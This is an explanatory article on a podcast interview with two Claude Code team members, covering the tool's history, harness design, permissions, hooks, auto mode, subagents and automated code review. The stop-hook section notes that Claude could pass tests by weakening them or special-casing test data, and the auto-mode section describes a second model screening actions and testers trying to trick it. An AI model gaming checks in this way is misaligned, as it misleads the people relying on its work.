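# Boris Cherny and Cat Wu on the AI &amp; I podcast: how the makers of Claude Code use it

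## The interview and the program it discusses

Claude Code is a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and a language model carries it out on the user's computer by reading and editing the project's files, running commands and checking the results. Anthropic launched it in February 2025 alongside a new model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. At a panel that AI Engineer (2026) wrote up, the programmer Simon Willison remembered it as a bullet point in that launch. A year later, Bloomberg covered it under the title *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026).

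On 29 October 2025, Every released an interview with Boris Cherny and Cat Wu, two of the people behind Claude Code, on its podcast AI & I. Every publishes writing about AI and builds software with it, and its chief executive, Dan Shipper, hosted the interview. AI & I's *Inside Claude Code From the Engineers Who Built It* (2025) runs for 70 minutes. Most of it is about how Anthropic's own engineers use the tool and how the team decides what to build.

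Shipper was a fan, and he opened by thanking his guests "from the bottom of my heart". His company builds its products with Claude Code and tests Anthropic's models before their release. The article that accompanied the episode, Every's *How to Use Claude Code Like the People Who Built It* (2025), also advertised the company's own beginners' course. Shipper asks the specific questions of a daily user, but he seldom presses for evidence.

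The article calls both guests "founding engineers", which is imprecise for Wu. *How Claude Code is built* (2025), which draws on interviews with the team, lists Cherny as the engineer who made the original prototype and Wu as the founding product manager. By January 2026 Fortune (2026) was describing Cherny as head of Claude Code. Wu told Shipper that Cherny set the technical direction and had been the "product visionary" for many of the features. She described her own role as a supporting one, which involved getting the pricing and packaging right and guiding each feature to release, from choosing which prototypes to try on Anthropic's staff to explaining the finished feature to users. Cherny thought this too modest and replied that Wu had a big part in the product's direction and that the ideas came from the whole team. He credited to-do lists and subagents (separate runs of the model that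 each do one task) to Sid Bidasaria, the project's second engineer.

Some open transcripts of the episode are automatic captions without speaker names, such as Every's *The Secrets of Claude Code From the Engineers Who Built It* (2025), where Claude Code often appears as "quad code". The others name the speakers, sometimes wrongly. Readers can safely credit a remark to one guest only where Every's article names the speaker or the content makes the speaker clear.

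### A model in a loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, programmers surround it with software, called a harness, that gives it tools, instructions and limits. Claude Code is a harness. Simon Willison (2025) writes on his blog that it lets Claude "run tools in a loop on your own machine".

Suppose a programmer opens a terminal (the window for typing commands to a computer), starts Claude Code in a project's folder and types that the dates on invoices are wrong. The harness sends the model this request and a description of the available tools. The model responds with a command, perhaps a search for the word "invoice". The harness runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The model can then pick a file to open, propose an edit and run the project's tests. If a test fails, the harness adds the error message to the input too, and the model tries again.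 The loop ends when the model responds without calling another tool. A model that repeatedly uses tools and reads the results until a task is done is called an agent.

The harness pauses for the user's permission before some steps. In August 2025, Anthropic's product page, *Your code’s new collaborator*, stated that Claude Code "never modifies your files without explicit approval", though users could choose to accept all edits automatically.

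Everything in this loop has to fit into the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time. That includes the request, the tool descriptions, every opened file and every command's output. Several of the design choices the guests defended are mainly ways to save space in the window.

Finished work usually goes to colleagues as a pull request, a set of proposed code changes that they review before the changes join the shared code.

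Most of the commands are in Bash, a text language programmers use to operate a computer. A line of Bash can list a folder, search a thousand files, start a program or fetch a web page. Earlier AI coding tools mostly worked inside a text editor, where they completed lines or answered questions in a side panel. Claude Code dropped the editor, and one of the guests thought this explained much of its success: "Everything you can do, Claude Code can do." Users can also run a Bash command inside Claude Code by typing an exclamation mark, and the output goes to both the screen and the model. That feature exists because one of the guests got annoyed at switching between two terminals and asked Claude for ideas.

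### How it began

Shipper asked how Anthropic had arrived at a coding tool without an editor. Cherny answered that "it was not intentional at all".

When Cherny joined Anthropic, he wrote his first pull request by hand. Adam Wolff, a colleague helping him settle in, rejected it for that reason and told him to use an internal tool, spelled "Clyde" or "Clide" in transcripts. The tool was a heavy research project in Python that took about a minute to start and had to index the code first. Cherny described the task, and about five minutes later the tool, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had produced the change on its first attempt. He still had to correct something, but he was astonished that this was possible and began to wonder whether programmers needed an editor.

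Some time later, he was experimenting with Anthropic's API, which lets other programs send requests to the model. He built a small chat program in the terminal so he wouldn't have to make a graphical interface. Then he gave the model tools, including Bash, and it began writing AppleScript, a language for automating a Mac, to answer his questions. He told Shipper that "the model just wants to use tools."

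Anthropic published its own history, "The Making of Claude Code", in July 2026, with recollections from many of those involved. A detailed retelling in Chinese, 凤凰网科技's *亲历者讲述* (2026), matches the main points of Cherny's story. It includes the hand-written pull request, which changed only five to ten lines, and Wolff's advice to use "clide", as the name is spelled there. It doesn't mention a rejection. Cherny made his own prototype, then called Claude CLI, in about two days. He posted it on the company's internal chat and got two or three likes. The next day at the office, he saw a colleague, Robert Boyce, writing code with it.

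Claude Code was only partly an accident. Anthropic was already looking for a coding agent, and the accidental part was that it turned up in a terminal. The company had built a coding assistant as an add-on for an editor as far back as 2022. In January 2024, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann began assembling an experimental team called Labs because he saw that nobody was yet selling a coding agent that could do real work. Cherny joined Labs that September and immediately started working in this area. He first proposed a small tool for checking code, and Mann pushed him to attempt something much bigger.

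The model's apparent eagerness to use Bash is more likely to have come from training than from a taste for tools. Cherny's story makes it sound like a spontaneous discovery, and to him it probably was one, but according to 凤凰网科技, Anthropic's researchers had been working towards it for years. Dawn Drain, who joined in 2021 to teach Claude to program, worked with colleagues in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to give models a lasting command line inside a sealed-off environment, so that they could run code and see what happened. By 2023 another team was connecting models to a Bash tool and to search. Drain also spent what she called an embarrassingly long time teaching Claude to write diffs, which list the exact lines to delete and add so that a file can be edited without being rewritten. It is unclear how much of this work went into Claude 3.5 Sonnet in particular. The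 model acted "unprompted" only in the sense that Cherny had not told it to use AppleScript or how to go about the task.

The anecdotes also vary a little between tellings. In one, Cherny asks the prototype what music he is listening to. According to Traces' *Summary* of a later interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator, the model wrote AppleScript to query his Mac. In the Chinese retelling, it took a screenshot of the Apple Music window and read the title from it. Both may have happened on different days, but these are memories and not a reliable source of technical detail.

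From October 2024, Cherny put nearly all his effort into the tool. Anthropic's staff got it in November, and the company approved it as a product in December. Six or seven people then built many of its core features in a two-week sprint. Wu recalled that early testers liked the idea but ran into a lot of bugs. In the Every interview, one guest dated the "magic moment", when the tool really worked, to the arrival of the Claude 4 models, and the Chinese retelling gives the same turning point. Much of the improvement therefore came from better models inside a harness that the team was trying to keep small.

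### Few tools, with Bash doing most of the work

One of the guests corrected Shipper when he suggested that Claude Code "just uses bash" instead of having a separate tool for each kind of action, such as finding, opening or editing a file. Claude Code had about a dozen tools at the time. The team added or removed some in most weeks and aimed to have fewer.

Their example was the LS tool, which listed the contents of a folder, as the Bash command "ls" also does. The team had removed it a week or two before the recording, having kept it until then because of permissions. Users can specify in a settings file that Claude Code may not read a certain folder. A dedicated listing tool makes this rule easy to enforce, since the harness can check the folder's name before running the tool. A Bash command is free text and can reach the same folder in many ways, so the harness needs a more elaborate check.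 Once Anthropic had built that check, the LS tool was no longer needed.

Having fewer tools helps the model modestly at every step, because each tool needs a description in the context window and is one more option that the model can choose wrongly. Cherny called the result "a little less choice for Claude" and "a little less stuff in context".

Claude Code kept a separate search tool for two reasons. The tool let the harness display results more neatly to the user, who still supervised most tasks, and it enforced the file rules more efficiently than a check on Bash could. Both reasons apparently still apply to some extent, since Anthropic's *Changelog*, the running list of changes to Claude Code, still mentions two dedicated search tools in August 2026: Grep, which looks for text inside files, and Glob, which looks for file names. The *Changelog* also records a fix to these tools, which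 had failed to apply the rules against reading certain files when a search went through a symbolic link, a file that points to another location on the disk. This suggests that dedicated tools can also let restricted files through, and that every way of reaching a file needs its own check.

"Bash does everything" therefore exaggerates what the team had built, though it fairly describes where the team was heading. Others at Anthropic had drawn the same lesson about agents in general. In October, Willison (2025) quoted Barry Zhang of Anthropic on a prototype meant to show that Claude Code was a general-purpose agent. Zhang wrote that his team had realised "bash + filesystem were all we needed".

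### Searching code without an index

A large project can hold millions of lines of code, far more than fits in a context window, so an agent has to find the few files it needs. About forty minutes in, Shipper read out a question from his colleagues at Every, who wanted to know why Anthropic had chosen "agentic RAG" over vector search. RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means fetching relevant text and giving it to the model before it answers.

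Vector search finds code using an index built in advance. Software splits the code into pieces, and a model turns each piece into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers. The system turns each question into an embedding too and returns the pieces whose numbers are closest. Agentic search uses no index. The model runs ordinary search commands, reads the results, and searches again with better terms.

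One of the guests said that Claude Code originally used embeddings, but the team gave them up. The first reason was that the index was hard to maintain. Code changes all the time, so the index needs constant rebuilding, and it also has to include edits that exist only on one programmer's machine. A coding agent makes this worse because its own edits put the index out of date while it works. A search command avoids the problem by reading the current files.

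The second reason was security. The team thought an index would give attackers another target at a large company using the tool. An index holds information derived from the company's private code, and someone has to host and protect it.

The guest's most important claim was that Claude models are so good at agentic search that it reaches "the same accuracy level" as the index. The guest gave no figures, and Shipper didn't ask for any. An Agilize study of Anthropic's engineering methods cites the podcast Latent Space for a different, stronger claim, that command search beat the index "by a lot", also without a figure.

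Some cases favour embeddings and others favour plain text search. If the code calls customers "accounts" throughout, a text search for "customer" finds nothing, while an embedding search might well find the relevant code. An agent can recover by trying other words, but each attempt takes time and fills more of the context window. When a programmer wants every use of a function whose name is known, a text search finds them all, while an embedding search that lists the closest matches may miss some. A convincing test would give the same model the same tasks in projects of different sizes, change only the search method, and measure the time and context used as well as the success rate.

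Anthropic's search could still be the better default even if it proved slightly less accurate in such a test, because it is never stale and creates no work for a company's security department. Users who want vector search can maintain their own index and add it through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect outside tools to a model.

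## Directing one agent: commands, plans, checks and memory

Cherny gives Claude Code more or less freedom depending on the task. When he is prototyping, he wants the simplest version that touches every part of the system, because building it shows him where the unknowns are. He lets Claude write it, sees where it goes wrong, presses Escape twice to return to an earlier checkpoint and has Claude try again. Shipper similarly gives Claude a one-sentence idea, looks at what it gets wrong, throws the code away and writes a better specification. He pointed out that this would have cost too much with a human engineer.

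When Cherny is confident Claude can finish a task in one attempt, he presses Shift+Tab to accept its edits automatically and does something else. For harder features, which might once have taken an engineer a few hours, he uses the same keys to switch to plan mode. Claude then reads the code and proposes a plan, and Cherny settles the plan with Claude before it writes any code.

The hard part is knowing which tasks need a plan. Cherny said that this changes with every model, in surprising ways, and that newer models need a plan less often. He thought newcomers planned too little because they assumed the agent could do anything. He said that, as of October 2025, it still couldn't do most things in one attempt.

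### Does planning first help?

Cherny told Shipper that agreeing on a plan first can easily double or triple the success rate, and Every repeated this as advice for complex tasks in its article. He gave no measurement and didn't define success. The claim can only hold for tasks the agent fails at least half the time, since a success rate above 50% cannot double.

In a controlled test inside Claude Code, Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, replaced Anthropic's model with a small open one, Qwen3-Coder-30B, and gave it the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. These are real software issues with tests that check whether a fix works. The model solved 42.8% of them without a plan and 48.2% when it first wrote itself a plan of at most eight steps. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the plan, it solved 57.8%, about a third more than without a plan. Some of that gain may come from extra reading,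 because the planner could spend up to 500 turns exploring the code before the repair began.

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same 500 tasks, with planning switched on and off. The study's custom harness shows the model its written plan at every turn, and the model updates the plan as it works, so this kind of planning is more like Claude Code's to-do list than its plan mode.

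| Model (size in billions of parameters) | Solved without plan | Solved with plan | Cost per task without plan | Cost per task with plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 (30) | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 |
| Nemotron-3 (120) | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 |
| Nemotron-3 (550) | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (128) | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 |

With a plan, the weakest model nearly doubled its success rate, and the share of its runs that ended without any file edits fell from 68.6% to 27.8%. The two strongest models solved about as many tasks either way, but planning cut their costs by roughly 30%, mostly because they did less repeated checking after the edit.

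Neither experiment had a person read and correct the plan, which is the main thing plan mode adds. The benchmark tasks also come with written problem descriptions, whereas a request at work may leave out much of what the user wants. Catching a misunderstanding before Claude writes the code could therefore help much more than these results suggest. Cherny may be right about his own work, but nobody seems to have measured it.

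People who review plans should look hardest at how Claude intends to test the change. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared agents' work with lists of points that a full plan should cover. Averaged over six models, Claude Code covered 79.7% of the points about where to make the change, 64.5% of those about how to make it, and only 41.6% of those about constraints and validation. To get more out of planning, one of the guests told Claude that they were brainstorming and that it should ask about anything unclear, because it didn't naturally ask questions.

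### Stored instructions: /commit and /feature-dev

A slash command stores the instructions for a request that comes up many times a day, so the user doesn't have to type them out each time. The team's most basic example is /commit. A commit is a saved set of changes to a project, with a message that describes them. When Cherny types /commit, the harness runs a few Bash commands before the model starts and adds their output to the stored instructions, so Claude doesn't need extra turns to find out what has changed. The instructions also specify exactly how to make the commit. The command approves certain actions in advance, including committing the changes and pushing them to the shared repository, so Claude doesn't stop to ask about each one. It runs on Haiku, Anthropic's cheaper and faster model, because the job needs little intelligence.

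Bidasaria's /feature-dev is for bigger jobs. Claude asks the user exactly what they want, writes a specification, turns it into a detailed plan, makes a to-do list and works through it. A user could ask for all this in plan mode, but the command makes sure Claude asks the questions first every time. The team also has a command for code review.

Claude can also call a slash command itself. The guests described this as part of a wider approach of giving people and the model the same tools. The team only has to write the commit procedure once, and a user who sees Claude call a command learns that it exists. When Shipper asked how designing for both people and the model differs from designing for one, one guest replied, "Surprisingly, it's the same", but qualified this with "so far".

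When Claude writes five lines for what should be a one-line change, the guests tell it "simplify it". Shipper asked why they hadn't turned this into a command. One of them replied that commands are for requests that would otherwise take two or three lines, and that Claude understands these two words without help. By May 2026, Anthropic's documentation nevertheless listed a ready-made /simplify.

By then, custom slash commands had become part of a broader feature called skills. A skill is a folder with a file of instructions. The user can call it by name, and Claude can load it by itself when it seems relevant. According to Anthropic, the instructions only take up space in the context window once someone uses the skill. Old command files still work, though Anthropic recommends skills. Built-in commands such as /compact run code inside Claude Code instead of giving the model a stored prompt.

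### Permissions and stop hooks

One guest remembered a marketing colleague, new to the terminal, who got about thirty permission questions from Claude Code. Cherny recommended that a team keep a shared settings file, settings.json, with its code. The file can list commands that Claude may run without asking and commands that it may not run. A team might allow its test command and block fetching web pages, and everyone on the project then gets the same rules. Because the harness enforces them, a blocked command stays blocked even if the model tries to run it, barring bugs like the one with symbolic links.

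Users can also impose fixed rules on the model with hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at particular points. The team added hooks after users complained that Claude had been waiting for permission while they were out getting coffee. Those users wanted a message on Slack. A stop hook runs when Claude has finished its turn, just before it hands back control. Cherny said you can use one to "make the model keep going until the thing is done." His example runs the project's tests and tells Claude to continue if any fail.

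In the example of the wrong invoice dates, Claude finds the function that formats dates, swaps the day and the month, and ends its turn. The hook runs the tests, and one fails because the monthly summary uses the same function and is still written for the old order. Claude receives the error, corrects the summary and ends its turn again. This time every test passes, and the user gets control back.

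If American customers should have kept the old date order and no test covers their invoices, those invoices are now wrong and the hook can't detect it. Claude could also have got past the hook by weakening the failing test, or by writing code that only handles the dates in the tests. Cherny said this kind of scaffolding can get "deterministic outcomes" from a model that isn't deterministic, though it would be more accurate to call the stopping rule deterministic. The quality of the work still depends on the tests, and if Claude can't make them pass, it may keep spending money until some other limit stops it.

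In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, Khatri (2026) gave real tasks to Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, then ran tests that the agents had never seen. One task required a program to renew its login token before the token caused trouble. The agent wrote code that tried again after a failure, which is sensible but didn't meet the requirement. A stop hook would have caught this only if someone had already written a test for it.

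### From skipping permissions to auto mode

Shipper admitted he avoids permission questions by starting Claude Code with an option that skips them all. Cherny replied that some of this happened at Anthropic too, but that the company didn't recommend it because a model "can do weird stuff".

Anthropic later built a middle way, auto mode. An automated check reviews each action, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. When it blocks an action, Claude looks for another route. Anthropic's staff had auto mode from January 2026 and the public from 24 March, according to Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026). In May, Anthropic extended it to the Pro plan (Anthropic, 2026). In an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic said that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude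 apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans.

Thariq Shihipar, a member of the Claude Code team, explained to Willison that the check uses a second model, a version of Claude Sonnet, to review the proposed action together with the conversation so far. Unlike a fixed list of permitted commands, this check can let Claude push code when the user has written "push this to GitHub" and refuse when the user has written "don't push".

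Anthropic says that in its own tests, auto mode caught more dangerous commands than manual review did. Wu told Willison that the company had hired outside testers to trick auto mode and had dealt with every problem they found, but that it still doesn't catch everything. Manual review may be easy to beat, since someone facing thirty questions in a row will probably stop reading them. The second model can also misjudge an action, so a team that must never allow a particular command still has good reason to write a rule against it.

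### Keeping lessons for next time

Claude doesn't remember one session in the next unless someone writes the lesson down, usually in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions about a project. When people on the team notice a mistake in a pull request, they tag Claude in a comment and tell it to add the lesson to the file. They may also ask it for a test or a lint rule, which is an automatic check for a pattern in the code. One of the guests estimated that Claude writes close to all of the team's tests and all of its internal lint rules. Tests and lint rules are stronger than a line in CLAUDE.md, which the model can overlook, because they keep failing until someone deals with the problem.

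Some people at Anthropic go further and have Claude write a diary entry after every task, recording what it tried and why things didn't work. Other agents then read the entries and draw general observations. Wu explained that one entry isn't enough because if she tells Claude to make a button pink, she doesn't want it to make all buttons pink in future. A pattern across many conversations might show whether an instruction was a one-off or a general rule, which a single conversation doesn't.

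Shipper's company, Every, calls this way of building up lessons "compounding engineering". He said each new feature normally makes the next one harder to add, and the aim is to make it easier instead. After finishing a feature, Every's engineers record what the plan missed and which problems came up in testing, then put those lessons into their prompts, commands and subagents. Shipper said this lets him do useful work in codebases he doesn't understand. The guests told a similar story about their new manager, Fiona, who hadn't programmed for about ten years and contributed changes on her first day. These anecdotes are encouraging, but they don't show how much of the benefit came from the stored lessons and how much from Claude's ability to make sense of unfamiliar code.

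In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether instruction files help. (AGENTS.md is the file's name in several other agents.) They collected 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had written instruction files, and added 300 tasks from popular projects that had none. Four combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, attempted each task once without a file and once with a file the agent had generated. They also attempted each of the 138 tasks once with the developers' own file.

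Files written by the agents lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the popular projects and 2 points on the others, while those written by developers raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, and Claude Code was the one agent that did no better with the developers' files. The agent-written files raised costs by 20% to 23%. The agents did follow the files' instructions. When a file mentioned uv, a Python tool, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise they almost never did. They also ran more tests and read more files, but an overview of the project didn't help them find the right files sooner.

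Khatri got a similar result from 288 runs on 17 tasks. Claude Code passed 53.3% of the time without instructions and 55.6% with them, and Codex did slightly worse with them. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit. One project's instruction file included a warning that the full set of tests took over twenty minutes. With the warning, Claude ran the full set less often and finished about 24% sooner. This suggests that such a warning is a good instruction, though the result comes from only five tasks.

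These results are evidence mainly against files that describe a project in general terms, including files an agent writes for itself. Claude Code had a built-in command for starting such a file, /init, which Anthropic's *Built-in slash commands* listed in the week of the episode. The results are weaker evidence against the team's habit of adding a line after a mistake. Both studies scored agents on whether tests passed, so a file that stopped Claude from breaking a team rule would have improved the score only if a test checked that rule. Neither study followed a team as its notes built up over months, so compounding engineering remains untested.

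### What newer models no longer need

Cherny expected many of these aids to disappear. According to one transcript, he said, "The model kind of tends to subsume everything over time." The day before the recording, he had deleted about 2,000 tokens, or very roughly 1,500 words, from the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model. Opus 4.1 had needed them, but Sonnet 4.5 didn't. He thought the team would probably remove plan mode too, once Claude could tell from a request when to plan. The guests weren't worried about wasted work. They said they would build anything that improved Claude Code and hoped to get rid of it in three months.

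Cherny was right about the system prompt. Wu and Shihipar told Willison that by July 2026 it was 80% shorter for the newest models, while older ones still got the full version. Examples had helped earlier models but made the newer ones less creative. Prohibitions could clash with what the user asked for later. Other instructions were right only about 90% of the time. For instance, the prompt had told Claude always to verify interface changes, which wastes time if the user only wants a word changed. Willison noted that OpenAI gives similar advice for GPT-5.6, and reports that shorter prompts raised scores in a sample of its internal tests by roughly 10% to 15%.

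In a talk at Y Combinator's Startup School, which Huxiu's *对话Claude Code之父* (2026) presents in Chinese, Cherny said the team decides what to cut by deleting the whole prompt, then putting it back line by line and measuring what each line does. He said the model was slightly smarter with no prompt at all, but the team keeps some of it so that Claude Code behaves as users expect. He advised users to delete their own skills, hooks and instruction files every six months and to restore an instruction only when the model repeatedly fails without it. (The text has "quantum D", almost certainly a mishearing of CLAUDE.md.) A team that practises compounding engineering would, in following this advice, have to throw away much of what it had saved, at least as an experiment.

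Plan mode has lasted longer than Cherny expected. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (August 2026) still recommends it for work with several stages or unclear requirements, and users can now enter it by typing /plan. Claude can't edit the source code until the user approves the plan, except in some sessions that allow permission checks to be bypassed. The tip about asking questions is now built into the product, since Shihipar added a tool that lets Claude question the user.

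Training can nevertheless give a model some of the benefit of planning. Thangarajah and colleagues trained their small model on 576 successful runs in which another model had planned before doing the work. Its score without a plan rose from 42.8% to 52.8%. Writing a plan added another three points, so training had replaced much of the benefit but not all.

Permissions are harder to replace with a more capable model, because users still want to decide what the model may touch. Cherny said in the talk that almost all the code left in the harness, apart from the interface, deals with security, permissions and the automatic analysis of commands and code.

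## Subagents: dividing work among several copies of the model

A single agent keeps everything it reads in one conversation. Subagents let Claude Code divide the work among several conversations. According to Anthropic's documentation from October 2025, each subagent has its own purpose, system prompt and context window. It works independently and returns its results to the main conversation.

A subagent starts as a text file with a name, a description of when to use it, and instructions. The file can also restrict the subagent to certain tools and specify a model. Claude gives a subagent a task when its description seems to fit or when the user asks for it by name. One of Anthropic's examples is a code reviewer that looks at the latest changes, works through a checklist and sorts its findings by urgency. It has tools for reading, searching and running Bash but none for editing, which is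 only a partial safeguard because Bash commands can also change files.

Suppose Claude has to search forty files to find the two that format invoice dates. In a single conversation, the text of all forty fills the context window. A subagent can read them and report only the two that matter. But the main agent receives only the report, so it probably won't detect a third file that the subagent missed. The subagent also starts without the main agent's information and may spend time gathering it again.

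A slash command stores instructions too, but Claude normally follows them in the current conversation. Cherny uses both subagents and commands for code review. While he is working, he gives the review to a subagent, because the material it reads is irrelevant to what he'll do next. In the automated checks on a pull request, he uses a command, since nobody continues that conversation afterwards. He told Shipper that the choice might be a matter of taste. A command can also start subagents, and the team's review command starts several.

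By late November 2026, Anthropic's documentation described subagents as running in the background by default and able to start their own subagents, up to a limit. Subagents can't use the tool for asking the user questions, so it helps to settle anything unclear before Claude delegates the work.

### What a second context window adds

Cherny said that a Reddit thread had inspired the team when subagents were new. Someone had made subagents to act as a front-end developer, a back-end developer, a designer, a tester and a product manager. Cherny found this cute but perhaps "too anthropomorphic". He thought the real value came from "uncorrelated context windows", meaning that the agents haven't seen each other's conversations.

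This makes sense for code review. The context window of the agent that wrote the code contains its reasons for writing it that way, while a fresh reviewer has to judge the code as it stands. But "uncorrelated" is too strong if both agents run on the same model. If one copy of Claude misreads a function as returning dates in American order, a second copy may well make the same mistake. A fresh context window helps with mistakes that come from the conversation, but not ones that come from the model's training. A test that runs the function could catch both kinds.

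Shipper gives his subagents opposing aims as well. He has Claude Code download his card transactions and pick out likely business expenses. Two subagents, one representing him and the other the company, then argue over what he should claim. A single agent would have to balance the two interests, and Shipper might never see the arguments it dismissed. He didn't say whether the result was more accurate than a single agent's list.

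By June 2026, Cherny was speaking more warmly of personas. In Fortune's *Anthropic Claude Code creator* (2026), he says that Anthropic reviews code with several Claude agents that have different personas and perspectives, and that they "catch pretty much every bug". He had allowed in 2025 that there might be something to the idea, so this isn't quite a reversal. The team's reviewers already had different assignments then, and an assignment such as "read the project's history" is a more specific instruction than a job title.

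### Finding bugs, then trying to refute them

The review command that Cherny described to Shipper works in two rounds. In the first, one subagent checks the change against the rules in CLAUDE.md, another looks through the project's history, and another searches for obvious bugs. The command merges duplicate findings. Many of the remaining findings are false alarms, so in the second round about five more subagents try to filter them out. Cherny said this leaves all the real issues and none of the false ones.

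To take an invented example, suppose the first subagents report 20 problems, of which 8 are real, and the checkers in the second round reject 90% of the false findings but also 10% of the real ones. On average, 1.2 false findings and 7.2 real ones remain. The share of findings that are real rises from 40% to 86%, and the programmer has about 8 to read instead of 20. But the checkers also reject an average of 0.8 real bugs per review.

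Cherny's claim is literally true only if the first subagents never miss a real bug and the checkers never reject one. The second round can't recover a bug that the first round missed. If the change in the example contained 10 bugs, the programmer would learn of 72% of them on average.

Adding checkers helps much less if they all make the same mistakes. Suppose five checkers examine every finding, each wrongly accepts a false one 10% of the time, and the majority decides. If their errors are independent, the majority accepts a false finding less than 1% of the time. If they all err on the same findings, it accepts one 10% of the time, the same as a single checker. Cherny didn't say whether his five checkers vote on each finding or divide the findings up.

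Anthropic later sold a more thorough version as Code Review and published some figures from its own use. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. According to The Decoder, the system found problems in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, with an average of 7.5 per change. InfoQ (2026) reports that it found problems in 31% of changes under 50 lines, with an average of 0.5. Reviews took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 each, and some developers doubted this was practical for teams with many pull requests.

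Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. In the invented example, 14% of the remaining findings were false, so Anthropic's checkers may be far better than the imaginary ones. But engineers can ignore a wrong comment without marking it, so the true error rate may be higher. None of these figures show how many bugs the system missed, so they can't be used to test the claim that it finds "pretty much every bug".

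### Who approves the change

In the Every interview, one of the guests said that Claude did the first step of every code review at Anthropic but that a human still approved the change. The announcement of Code Review likewise called approval "still a human call". But by July 2026, Claude alone reviewed some changes to Claude Code's "outer layers", Wu told Willison. Changes to its core still needed manual review by a code owner, the person responsible for that part of the code. The system prompt also has a code owner.

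Wu said it had taken more than six months to get this far. At first, people reviewed everything. When the team saw that the automated review was catching every issue in changes to certain files, it stopped requiring human review for those files. After an incident, the team looks at the pull requests that caused it and works out how the automated review could have caught the problem. It then adds them to a set of test cases that later versions of the review must pass.

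This is much better evidence than a general impression, because the team compared Claude with human reviewers on the same code. But "every issue" can only mean every issue that somebody found. Once people stop reading changes to a file, the comparison ends, and the team learns of a missed bug only when it causes trouble, which could take a long time if the bug quietly exposes data. The team could continue the comparison by having people review a random sample of these changes, but Wu didn't say whether it does.

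### Migrations, ten items at a time

Cherny uses ten or more subagents mostly for big migrations, which require the same kind of change throughout a project. The team had recently switched testing frameworks, for example. The main agent makes a to-do list of everything that needs changing and gives the items to subagents, perhaps ten at a time. One of the guests said a growing number of Anthropic's staff were using over $1,000 worth of Claude a month, and that migrations were the common reason.

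Migrations suit subagents because each file can usually be changed without waiting for the others, and a program can check the result. If a new lint rule applies to 400 files, the lint program shows at once which files still break it, so nobody has to read 400 edits closely to find them. Without such a check, one misunderstanding could end up in hundreds of files. Even switching testing frameworks, which the guest called "super easy to verify", needs some care, since a converted test may pass only because it now checks less.

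The best-documented example is far larger than anything the guests described. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript, and Claude Code depends on it. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and in May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, whose compiler rules out many memory errors. The original was 535,496 lines long. Sumner describes the work in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

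Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns, and Claude wrote a guide from the discussion. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. For each file, one Claude wrote the translation, two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the change was wrong. In one case, a reviewer caught an error in code that had compiled. The code gave a library some memory to use later but freed that memory immediately.

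About two minutes into the full run, the agents began to interfere with one another because they shared a working folder, and some ran commands that set aside or discarded everyone's unsaved changes. Sumner banned those commands and divided 64 Claudes among four copies of the project. At the peak they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet. Fixing one structural problem then exposed about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided among themselves and fixed.

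Bun's existing test suite, with about a million individual checks, made the project feasible. It was written in TypeScript, so it could test the Rust version without being translated. Two days after the first full run on the test servers, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. After 11 days, the tests passed on all six platforms.

The Decoder's *Bun ditches Zig for Rust with help from Claude Fable 5* puts the cost at roughly $165,000, or about 31 cents per line of the original. Sumner estimated that a small team would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic and was using one of its unreleased models, so he isn't neutral, but the result is in use. Willison noted that Anthropic appeared to have started shipping Claude Code on the Rust version to everyone on 17 June.

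### When several agents do better than one

A successful migration doesn't show that several agents are better in general. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each team had the same total step limit as a single agent, so each member had fewer steps. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, every kind of team did slightly worse than a single agent.

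| Arrangement | Software issues solved | Tokens used, compared with one agent (whole study) |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 52.2% | 1 |
| Separate agents, answers combined without checking | 44.4% | 1.6 times |
| Agents that discuss the task as equals | 49.4% | 3.6 times |
| A lead agent that directs and checks the others | 50.6% | 3.9 times |
| A lead agent plus discussion among the others | 51.1% | 6.2 times |

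The smaller differences may be due to chance, since each of the eight models attempted only 20 tasks per arrangement. Out of 160 attempts, the best team solved about two fewer issues than the single agents. Still, the results showed no sign that the extra tokens produced better fixes.

On other tasks the differences were large, in both directions. With a lead agent, success on financial analysis rose from 34.9% to 63.1%, because the agents could study news, company filings and business operations separately. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, success fell from 56.8% to between 17% and 35%. A single agent could look up a recipe, place the materials and craft the item. The team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, although neither job needed a separate agent.

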